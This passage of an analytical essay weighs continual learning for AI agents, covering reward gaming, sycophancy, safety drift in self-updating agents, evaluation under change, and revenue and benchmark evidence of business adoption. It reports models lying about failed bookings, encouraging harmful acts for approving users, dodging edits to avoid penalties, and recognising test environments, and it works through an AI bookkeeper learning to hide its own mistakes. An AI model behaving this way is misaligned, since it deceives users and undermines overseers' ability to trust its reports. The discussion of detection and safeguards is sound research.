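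The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Questions are often the right response to a vague request, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Under simplified Tab scores, for example, an edit with a 10 percent chance of acceptance earns −0.15 on average, while a question earns zero. Zero is the right score when an autocomplete tool stays silent, because the programmer just keeps typing. But if an agent that was asked to do a job also earns zero for not doing it, it scores best by avoiding hard jobs.

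Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users complain, which alerts developers to the problem. This is plausible for programmers, who soon find out whether code runs. But Cursor noticed the clarifying questions through its own monitoring rather than through complaints. The argument also assumes that users object to what the model has learned, and a year earlier many ChatGPT users had not objected to what that model had learned.

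### When users reward flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

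OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The company did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the ratings contributed to the flattery but may not have caused it alone.

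OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and the users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those A/B tests rely partly on thumbs ratings, and a model trained to earn thumbs up will probably do well on a test that counts them, so the A/B test was a weak check on that part of the training.

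OpenAI promised to test for flattery before release, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user metrics look good, and to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better target, but it takes longer to measure, and a user's opinion after three months depends on hundreds of replies, so it is hard to tell which ones shaped it.

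Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already produced a more extreme version of the problem in simulation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they repeatedly trained a Meta model with 8 billion weights on thumbs ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see this. Simulated users tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In conversations resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

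In another version of the therapy setting, only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded such replies. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and behaved well with everybody else. This worked because a model that can tell users apart can give one group bad advice without losing reward from the others. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, this model scored no worse than before training.

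Adding safety examples, even as 75 percent of the training data, reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings, but in the booking task the agent replaced its lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from taking the trip.

Other models played all the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen with real people. Williams and colleagues expect the effect to be worse in a model that learns separately for each user. A paid rater is usually anonymous to the model, but an AI bookkeeper that works for one owner has months to learn what he likes to hear.

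Later research has found milder forms in ordinary conversation. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models agreed with whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48 percent of cases. The data that developers use to teach models human preferences rewarded this agreement. The paper also cites disputed evidence that models flatter people before any training on human ratings, so ratings may strengthen a tendency that pre-training created.

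Keeping the weights fixed doesn't remove the problem. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a customer-service agent that stored its past cases in memory. After it received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, it began to associate refunds with high ratings. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The paper also describes an agent that offered refunds nobody had requested.

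One fix is to combine people's approval with a check that does not depend on it. Alibaba's Qwen app suggests further edits to a user's picture, and its developers used clicks to train the suggestions. According to *What to Edit Next* (2026), some suggestions did not fit the picture, so the developers added a separate check against the image. The share of such suggestions fell from 3.7 to 0.9 percent. In a 14-day trial with millions of users, people clicked on the final system's suggestions about a third more often than on those of a version that relied on instructions alone. Similarly, much of a bookkeeper's ledger could be checked against the bank statement, but the tone of a letter could not.

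### Testing a weekly thumbs up

In Patel's sketch for Dwarkesh Podcast, a weekly thumbs up or down decides which weeks to train on, and an agent can also game this kind of filter.

Suppose that in one week out of five the AI bookkeeper discovers a mistake of its own, which the owner would not notice before the year-end accounts. If it reports the mistake, he is annoyed and gives a thumbs up only half the time. If it hides the mistake, he gives a thumbs up 90 percent of the time. The model learns only from weeks that get a thumbs up. At first it hides one mistake in ten. In every 100 weeks with a mistake, it hides the mistake in 10 and gets a thumbs up in 9 of those. It reports the mistake in the other 90 and gets a thumbs up in 45. Of the 54 weeks with a mistake that the model learns from, it hid the mistake in 9, or 17 percent.

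If training makes the model behave as it did in those weeks, each round multiplies the odds that it hides a mistake by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Over four rounds, the share of mistakes it hides rises from 10 percent to 17, 26, 39 and then 54 percent. The owner's approval rate rises throughout, though he never asked the model to hide mistakes.

An accountant could inspect some weeks at random and discard any in which she finds a hidden mistake, but she would have to check more than 44 percent of them. If she checked only a quarter, a week with a hidden mistake would still pass 67.5 percent of the time, against 50 percent for an honest report. She could check fewer weeks if the ones she catches were used as negative examples. If a week that passes counts as 1, a thumbs down as 0 and a caught week as −1, then checking a quarter lowers the average for hiding a mistake to 0.75 × 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.425, below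 the 0.5 for reporting it. Cursor made the same fix for broken tool calls. The fix requires a training method that can learn from penalties, which plain self-distillation on approved weeks cannot do.

The owner's weekly verdict is also too infrequent to guide training alone. If a new way of working raised the owner's approval from 80 to 90 percent of weeks, a standard calculation shows that detecting the improvement reliably would take about 200 weeks each of the old and new ways, or nearly eight years in all. Patel's design partly avoids this because self-distillation takes the details from the session and uses the verdict only to choose between sessions. He also expects the model to learn from every user at once. That would supply enough verdicts, but it would also spread any habit that pleases most owners, including hiding mistakes.

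### Gaming in built environments

Models trained in advance can game their rewards too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training with 25 times as many artificially generated tasks as for the previous version. In some of these, an agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rewrite it so that the program's tests passed. In one task, the model found a cache left behind by a program that checks Python code, worked out its format, and recovered the deleted function's signature, which specifies the function's inputs. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found these cases with AI monitoring tools but did not publish how often they occurred, so we can't tell from them whether gaming is more or less common than in live training.

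The main difference is that the leftover cache can be fixed without any customer receiving a bad edit. After finding it, a developer can delete it, restart the same task and see whether the model now writes the function. Cursor's users were receiving the broken tool calls while the company looked for the cause.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and tries tricks in the fake one to get a better reward. If models can also recognise tests, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that they will behave well at work.

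### Testing a model that keeps changing

With fixed weights, a developer can at least test the model that customers will use. Amodei made this point to the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026. He said alignment has been easier because the millions of copies are all the same agent, even though they face a huge variety of situations. He thought agents that learn continuously would bring new alignment problems, and he doubted that such learning was necessary. He suggested that leaving it out might be one way to keep AI safe, perhaps under an international treaty.

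In the same month he had told Patel that there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. The two remarks are compatible, since a company could know how to do something and choose not to. But the company would lose little by that choice only if Amodei is right that models can do most of the work without continual learning. In Patel's view, it would lose most of what makes a worker valuable.

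In her talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan (2026) argues that much of AI evaluation and alignment assumes a static model. Developers test a model before release and publish the results in a model card, but the results may not hold once the model starts to change. The tests and the safety training are also too expensive to repeat continually, for example if every Fortune 500 company had its own model, updated every minute. A model that learns from its experience may also learn from repeated tests and adapt to passing them.

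Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) shows how a model could lose a safe habit without being attacked. Users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate reason, so a model that learns from satisfaction will gradually refuse less. For example, an AI bookkeeper might refuse to change a supplier's bank details after an emailed request until someone confirms them by telephone. If 199 out of 200 such requests are genuine, nearly every user finds the phone call a nuisance, and training on their reactions would remove it. The bookkeeper would then make the change for the fraudster who sent the remaining request, and the test it passed at release would no longer describe its behavior.

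Rewarding one habit can also change others for no obvious reason. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, mentions a model that talked about goblins more often after its developers rewarded a "Nerdy" conversational style. This was harmless, but nobody would have thought to test for it in advance.

The safeguard closest to current practice is to release updates in stages and test each one. Cursor runs its tests on every new version of Composer, the Qwen developers tried theirs on 5 percent of traffic, and Trajectory lets customers approve each release. For this to work, the developer has to compare each new version with the original as well as with the previous one, because small losses add up. If a test cannot detect a loss of less than 0.2 percentage points, a hundred updates could together lose almost 20 points without any one of them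 failing the test. At one update every five hours, a hundred updates take about three weeks. Oxford AIGI proposes a similar rule, called a drift bound, under which a model that moves too far from its tested state would automatically go back for testing.

Staged testing is affordable for Cursor because all its users share one model. If 10,000 firms each had an adapter that changed every week, and a thorough test cost $100, testing every version would cost $52 million a year. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to test after every step when a system adapts often and differently for each user. They propose letting copies of the system learn from many simulated histories before release, to see how they could change, and then using monitors to predict how each deployed copy will change. They concede that prediction may have fundamental limits, as it does in other complex systems.

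Chan suggests checks that need fewer resources and could run all the time. Small classifiers can monitor a model's output or internal activations for signs of trouble. *Metamorphic testing* checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, so it works even when nobody knows the right answer. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, whatever the laws are that year. The bookkeeper should treat a garage bill the same way whether the email with it is friendly or rude. Chan says that nobody has yet applied these methods to continual learning and that they are probably insufficient.

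Oxford AIGI also proposes building models with a fixed part that holds safe behaviour and another part that learns. It says that none of its proposals is fully developed.

A bad lesson is easier to delete from notes than from weights, but an agent with fixed weights still needs retesting as its notes grow. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) had agents do harmless household tasks in a simulation and store what they learned. Every 20 steps, it measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The rate rose sharply near the start for every model and never returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends checking any update, including a new note, when the agent stores it and again when it uses it.

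## What business adoption of AI says about the two views

Tests give only limited evidence about whether AI workers need to learn on the job. Employers' spending is another kind of evidence, because firms would presumably buy a cheap AI bookkeeper if it could do the work. In the winter of 2025–26, AI was earning a lot of money in programming and much less elsewhere, and Patel and Amodei gave different explanations for this.

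### Hiring as a yardstick

In his December 2025 essay, Patel called slow diffusion (the gradual spread of a new technology) "cope", an excuse for abilities that models lack. He compared buying AI with hiring, which companies do constantly even though it is hard to tell good candidates from bad ones and mistakes are expensive. An AI that matched a person would be much easier to take on, because it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy one it already trusted. He also quoted Byrnes, who asked how skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately if new technologies need so long to integrate.

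Patel concluded that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI with human-level ability. He put AI labs' revenue "4 orders of magnitude" below that amount, a factor of 10,000.

The comparison with hiring leaves out the arrangements firms can already rely on when they employ people. An immigrant bookkeeper arrives in a country that has employment contracts, professional qualifications, references and courts. The building firm's owner knows what to do if she steals from him, but may not know who is liable when an AI pays a fraudster. Obstacles like these should shrink as firms gain experience with AI, so they explain a delay of some years better than a permanent gap.

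Amodei answered in the February 2026 interview with Patel that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology, but not infinitely fast. Claude Code is very easy to set up, yet start-ups adopt it many months before large companies do. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it, and leaders have to decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, convince the managers below them and plan how to give it to 3,000 developers.

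Everyone could buy the same product, so a difference in the model's general ability cannot explain why large companies were slower to adopt it. But large companies have more old code and more unwritten rules, so the tool may be less useful there at first. Some of the delay could come from the tool's lack of context about the organisation.

Amodei agreed that current models are not AGI, so both men think the models' limited ability holds back adoption to some extent. They disagree about what happens once the ability exists. Amodei thought trillions of dollars in revenue might arrive a year or two after his "country of geniuses", and at most five years after. He based spending decisions on this estimate. He said Anthropic would go bankrupt if it bought $1 trillion of computing a year for 2027 and earned only $800 billion.

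Neither man set out detailed predictions, but their arguments imply different ones:

| | If missing ability holds adoption back | If adoption simply takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Grows until AI has covered the work that needs little local knowledge, then flattens far below total wages | Keeps multiplying every year, with large firms following small ones |
| Work automated first | Self-contained commissions, and jobs whose context is already in writing | Work with results that are easy to check, at firms that buy quickly |
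| Human help | Stays high at each workplace until models can learn there | Falls with each new model and as firms open their systems to agents |

### Revenue then and now

AI companies usually quote a *run rate*, or annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had reached $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. The company's filing for its stock-market listing gives $41 million, $386 million and $4.6 billion for those years, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). These totals are about half his figures or less, but they grew 9.4-fold and then 11.9-fold, which supports his claim of roughly tenfold growth a year.

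Auditors must check the annual figures in such a filing, so those figures are more reliable than the other numbers in this section, but the company's half-year and quarterly figures may be unaudited. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), but quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent. Even if revenue did not grow in the last quarter, the 2026 total would be about $50 billion, or 11 times the 2025 figure. Growth of 47 percent a quarter would multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. Amodei had guessed that growth would slow in 2026, and he expected revenue to grow three to ten times a year even with much more powerful AI.

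OpenAI's figures come from unnamed sources and are less certain. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the company's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but later reports do not support this. The Straits Times put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, nearly three times the figure a year earlier. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), the annualised figure was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, and quarterly results were nearly 20 percent below the company's projections.

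These figures allow a check of Patel's factor of 10,000. He wrote that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he told Amodei that all workers earn over $50 trillion. The table uses $20 trillion for knowledge workers and the two companies' combined annualized revenue. The results are rough because the companies count revenue differently and the table leaves out Google and other sellers.

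| Period | OpenAI and Anthropic, yearly rate | Knowledge workers' wages are larger by | All wages are larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | about $21 billion | 950 times | 2,400 times |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about $108 billion | 185 times | 460 times |

Patel therefore overstated the gap, which was closer to three orders of magnitude than four when he wrote. (Dividing the whole world's wages by Anthropic's 2025 revenue alone does give about 10,000.) The gap then shrank fivefold in about a year. Some of the remaining gap reflects price, because a firm that replaces a $60,000 worker will not pay $60,000 for the software. But even if AI did all knowledge work at a quarter of its present cost, it would bring in $5 trillion a year, 46 times what the two companies earn now. Patel's main point, that models are nowhere near replacing knowledge workers, still holds.

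His forecast for 2030 has held up less well. He expected laboratories to make significant progress on continual learning by then and to start earning hundreds of billions of dollars. The two companies are already earning at a combined rate above $100 billion a year, although no widely used product appears to update its weights for a single user or firm. If their revenue only doubled in the next year, it would pass $200 billion in 2027. As Amodei had said, large revenue evidently does not have to wait for continual learning. Patel also predicted that knowledge work would not be fully automated by 2030, and nothing so far contradicts that.

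### Who is paying, and for what

Anthropic's growth came largely from programming. Its early focus on this work brought it a steady stream of business customers, who mostly pay by use, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that attributes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI partly to its coding tool.

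*Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, about $8 billion in total, or $1.7 billion each on average. Anthropic also estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its revenue that year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage rules. So not all of its revenue comes from firms that have handed part of an ordinary job to AI.

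Surveys show that the number of firms using AI has grown much more slowly than Anthropic's revenue. The share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same US Census Bureau survey question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so most of that growth probably came from customers who already used AI and began to use far more of it. The comparison is rough because the survey covers only American firms and counts a firm that uses AI a little the same as one that uses it everywhere.

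Heavier use by existing customers is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of either view. If these customers were already using models for all the work that can be done without local knowledge, they would have stopped increasing their spending. If slow approval were the main obstacle, more of the growth should have come from firms that had just approved AI.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 percent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who reported any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. Patel could argue that the agents do not replace enough work to matter, while Amodei could argue that firms pay for the tools before they reorganise around them. Competition might also force firms to pass the savings on to customers,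 so profits would not rise even if the agents worked very well.

McKinsey's figures come from managers' own reports, which can be misleading. Patel reminded Amodei of a study in which experienced developers working on code they knew well felt faster with AI tools but got about 20 percent less done. Amodei replied that the gains inside Anthropic were unmistakable. He estimated that its coding models sped up the company's work by 15 to 20 percent, compared with perhaps 5 percent six months earlier.

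### Help needed where adoption is fastest

Delays in adoption matter least inside the AI laboratories, where staff get new models early and want to use them. If agents still need help there, legal review and procurement are not the reason. OpenAI reports that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully.

This is some of the best evidence that ability still limits automation, but it does not show which ability is missing, because OpenAI did not report why people stepped in. A researcher who corrects a faulty statistical test makes up for the model's lack of general skill, while one who explains that the team abandoned a method last spring supplies organisational context. A better-trained model would need fewer such corrections, but it would still need the context unless it could find it in the files.

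Ability inside the laboratories is also improving quickly. In late 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. This estimate and Amodei's 15 to 20 percent both fit his description of a snowball gathering speed, but they do not give an exact growth rate, because METR's estimate concerned an internal model and may not measure the same thing.

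### Tests on realistic work

The *Remote Labor Index* measures how much paid freelance work an AI can finish by itself. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects, including floor plans, advertisements, data analysis and web applications, from freelancers on Upwork. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* (2025), the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The AI receives the client's brief and files. Human experts compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

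When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 10 November, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3 percent, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and the next best model completed 21.3 percent, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). The top score doubled about every three months over that year, but it can double only once more before it reaches the 100 percent limit.

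Only part of the rise came from better models. The original set-up let an agent spend $30 on each project, and the newer one allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The $150 limit is not much less than the $200 a client paid for the median project. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that criticises each piece of work as a demanding client would.

The index contains almost no organisational context. Scale AI excluded projects that involve talking to clients or take a long time to evaluate, and the freelancers were outsiders too. Patel would therefore expect fast progress on this self-contained work, and such progress also fits Amodei's view. The low starting point is more informative, because in October 2025 the best agent failed 97.5 percent of the projects even though they required no knowledge of an employer. A lack of ordinary skill was therefore a large part of what held AI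 back, which supports Greenblatt's early objection that agents failed because they were poor agents.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Professionals wrote its tasks from their own work and attached the files a model would need. This gives the model some context, but it can't ask questions or learn over several drafts. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in about 71 percent of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the same model completed 2.5 percent of projects. Neither test requires much knowledge of one company, so the difference must come mostly from the kind of work and the standard used to judge it. GDPval asks largely for documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many Remote Labor Index projects need videos or 3D models with several files that fit together.

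AI judges can also inflate such scores. The Center for AI Safety tuned one on older models until it matched human judges, but it then credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9 percent of projects, while people had accepted only 6.25 percent. In one failed project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom instead of rendering its own crude 3D model, and a judge would have to open the model to notice. OpenAI also warns that GDPval's automatic grader can't fully replace experts.

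The Epoch AI test that no model passed was closer to employment than the freelance projects were, because it used tasks from the organisation's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that even the two models that lead Epoch's general capabilities index fell short. Fable 5.2 thus finished two fifths of the freelance projects but did not pass Epoch's test. Patel predicts this pattern, since staff work usually depends more on how one organisation does things. But Epoch's tasks may also have been harder, or its standard higher, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of context.

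Demand for freelancers has not simply collapsed. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were combining skills in new ways and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. But those projects are the most likely to benefit from AI, and OpenAI has an interest in the result. The study appeared one day after Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so it cannot show how clients responded to that model.

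### Why programming fits both explanations

Businesses adopted AI for programming first, as both views predict. Models can easily practise on code, which favours training in advance, and much of the context they need is written down in the repository, as Patel and Amodei had agreed. Programmers are also unusually willing to try new software, which fits the argument about diffusion.

AI agents often fail the programming projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to Welingelichte Kringen. Coding agents probably earn more at firms because a programmer is there to correct them, whereas the index requires them to deliver a finished product without help. High spending on coding agents is therefore good evidence that they are useful to programmers, but weaker evidence that they can replace them.

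It would be useful to compare jobs that differ in only one of these respects. Insurance claims work that has a long written history but is hard to simulate would test the value of readable context, while a task that is easy to simulate but depends on unwritten local habits would test the value of practice. Revenue figures are not broken down this way, and each new model arrives before firms have finished adopting the previous one, so it is hard to separate the effects of better models from the slower process of adoption.

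### The first week against the sixth month

The most direct test would follow one agent at one firm. Suppose the building firm counts the corrections its AI bookkeeper needs in its first week and again in its sixth month. The count might fall because the agent had learned about the firm or because the developer had replaced the model. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8 to 41.3 percent in about four months, so a new model could easily account for all the improvement.

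The firm could separate these causes in the sixth month by giving the same work to a fresh copy of the current model. The fresh copy could read the ledger, contracts and emails, but not the notes or weight changes that the experienced copy had built up. A human bookkeeper with six months at the firm would do the work as well. With invented numbers, the corrections per hundred entries might come out in one of three ways:

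| Result | Fresh copy | Experienced copy | Human after six months | Which view it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading is enough | 3 | 3 | 3 | Amodei's: the model gets what it needs from the files in its context window |
| Notes are enough | 12 | 3 | 3 | Lambert's: lasting improvement does not require new weights |
| Neither is enough | 12 | 11 | 3 | Patel's: models lack a way to learn the job |

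The firm could not tell these apart by counting only the corrections the experienced copy needs. An agent that needs as much help in its sixth month as in its first might have learned nothing, or might have read everything important on its first morning. The "notes are enough" result depends on the experienced copy's weights having stayed fixed. If the developer had also updated them, the firm would need another copy with the notes but the original weights.

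The fresh copy should work with the same staff, because people also learn how to give an agent instructions. Several firms would have to run the test to limit the effect of chance, and whoever counts the corrections should not know which copy did the work. Jobs with frequent, similar decisions would give clear results soonest, while a small firm's month-end close would take years.

No published study appears to have run this comparison in a real workplace. The tests in a simulated bank came close, but the agent repeated the same tasks. The study of customer-support staff measured the people rather than the AI. Companies that sell agents probably have much of the necessary data, since they can see when each customer started, which model was running and how often the customer's staff stepped in.
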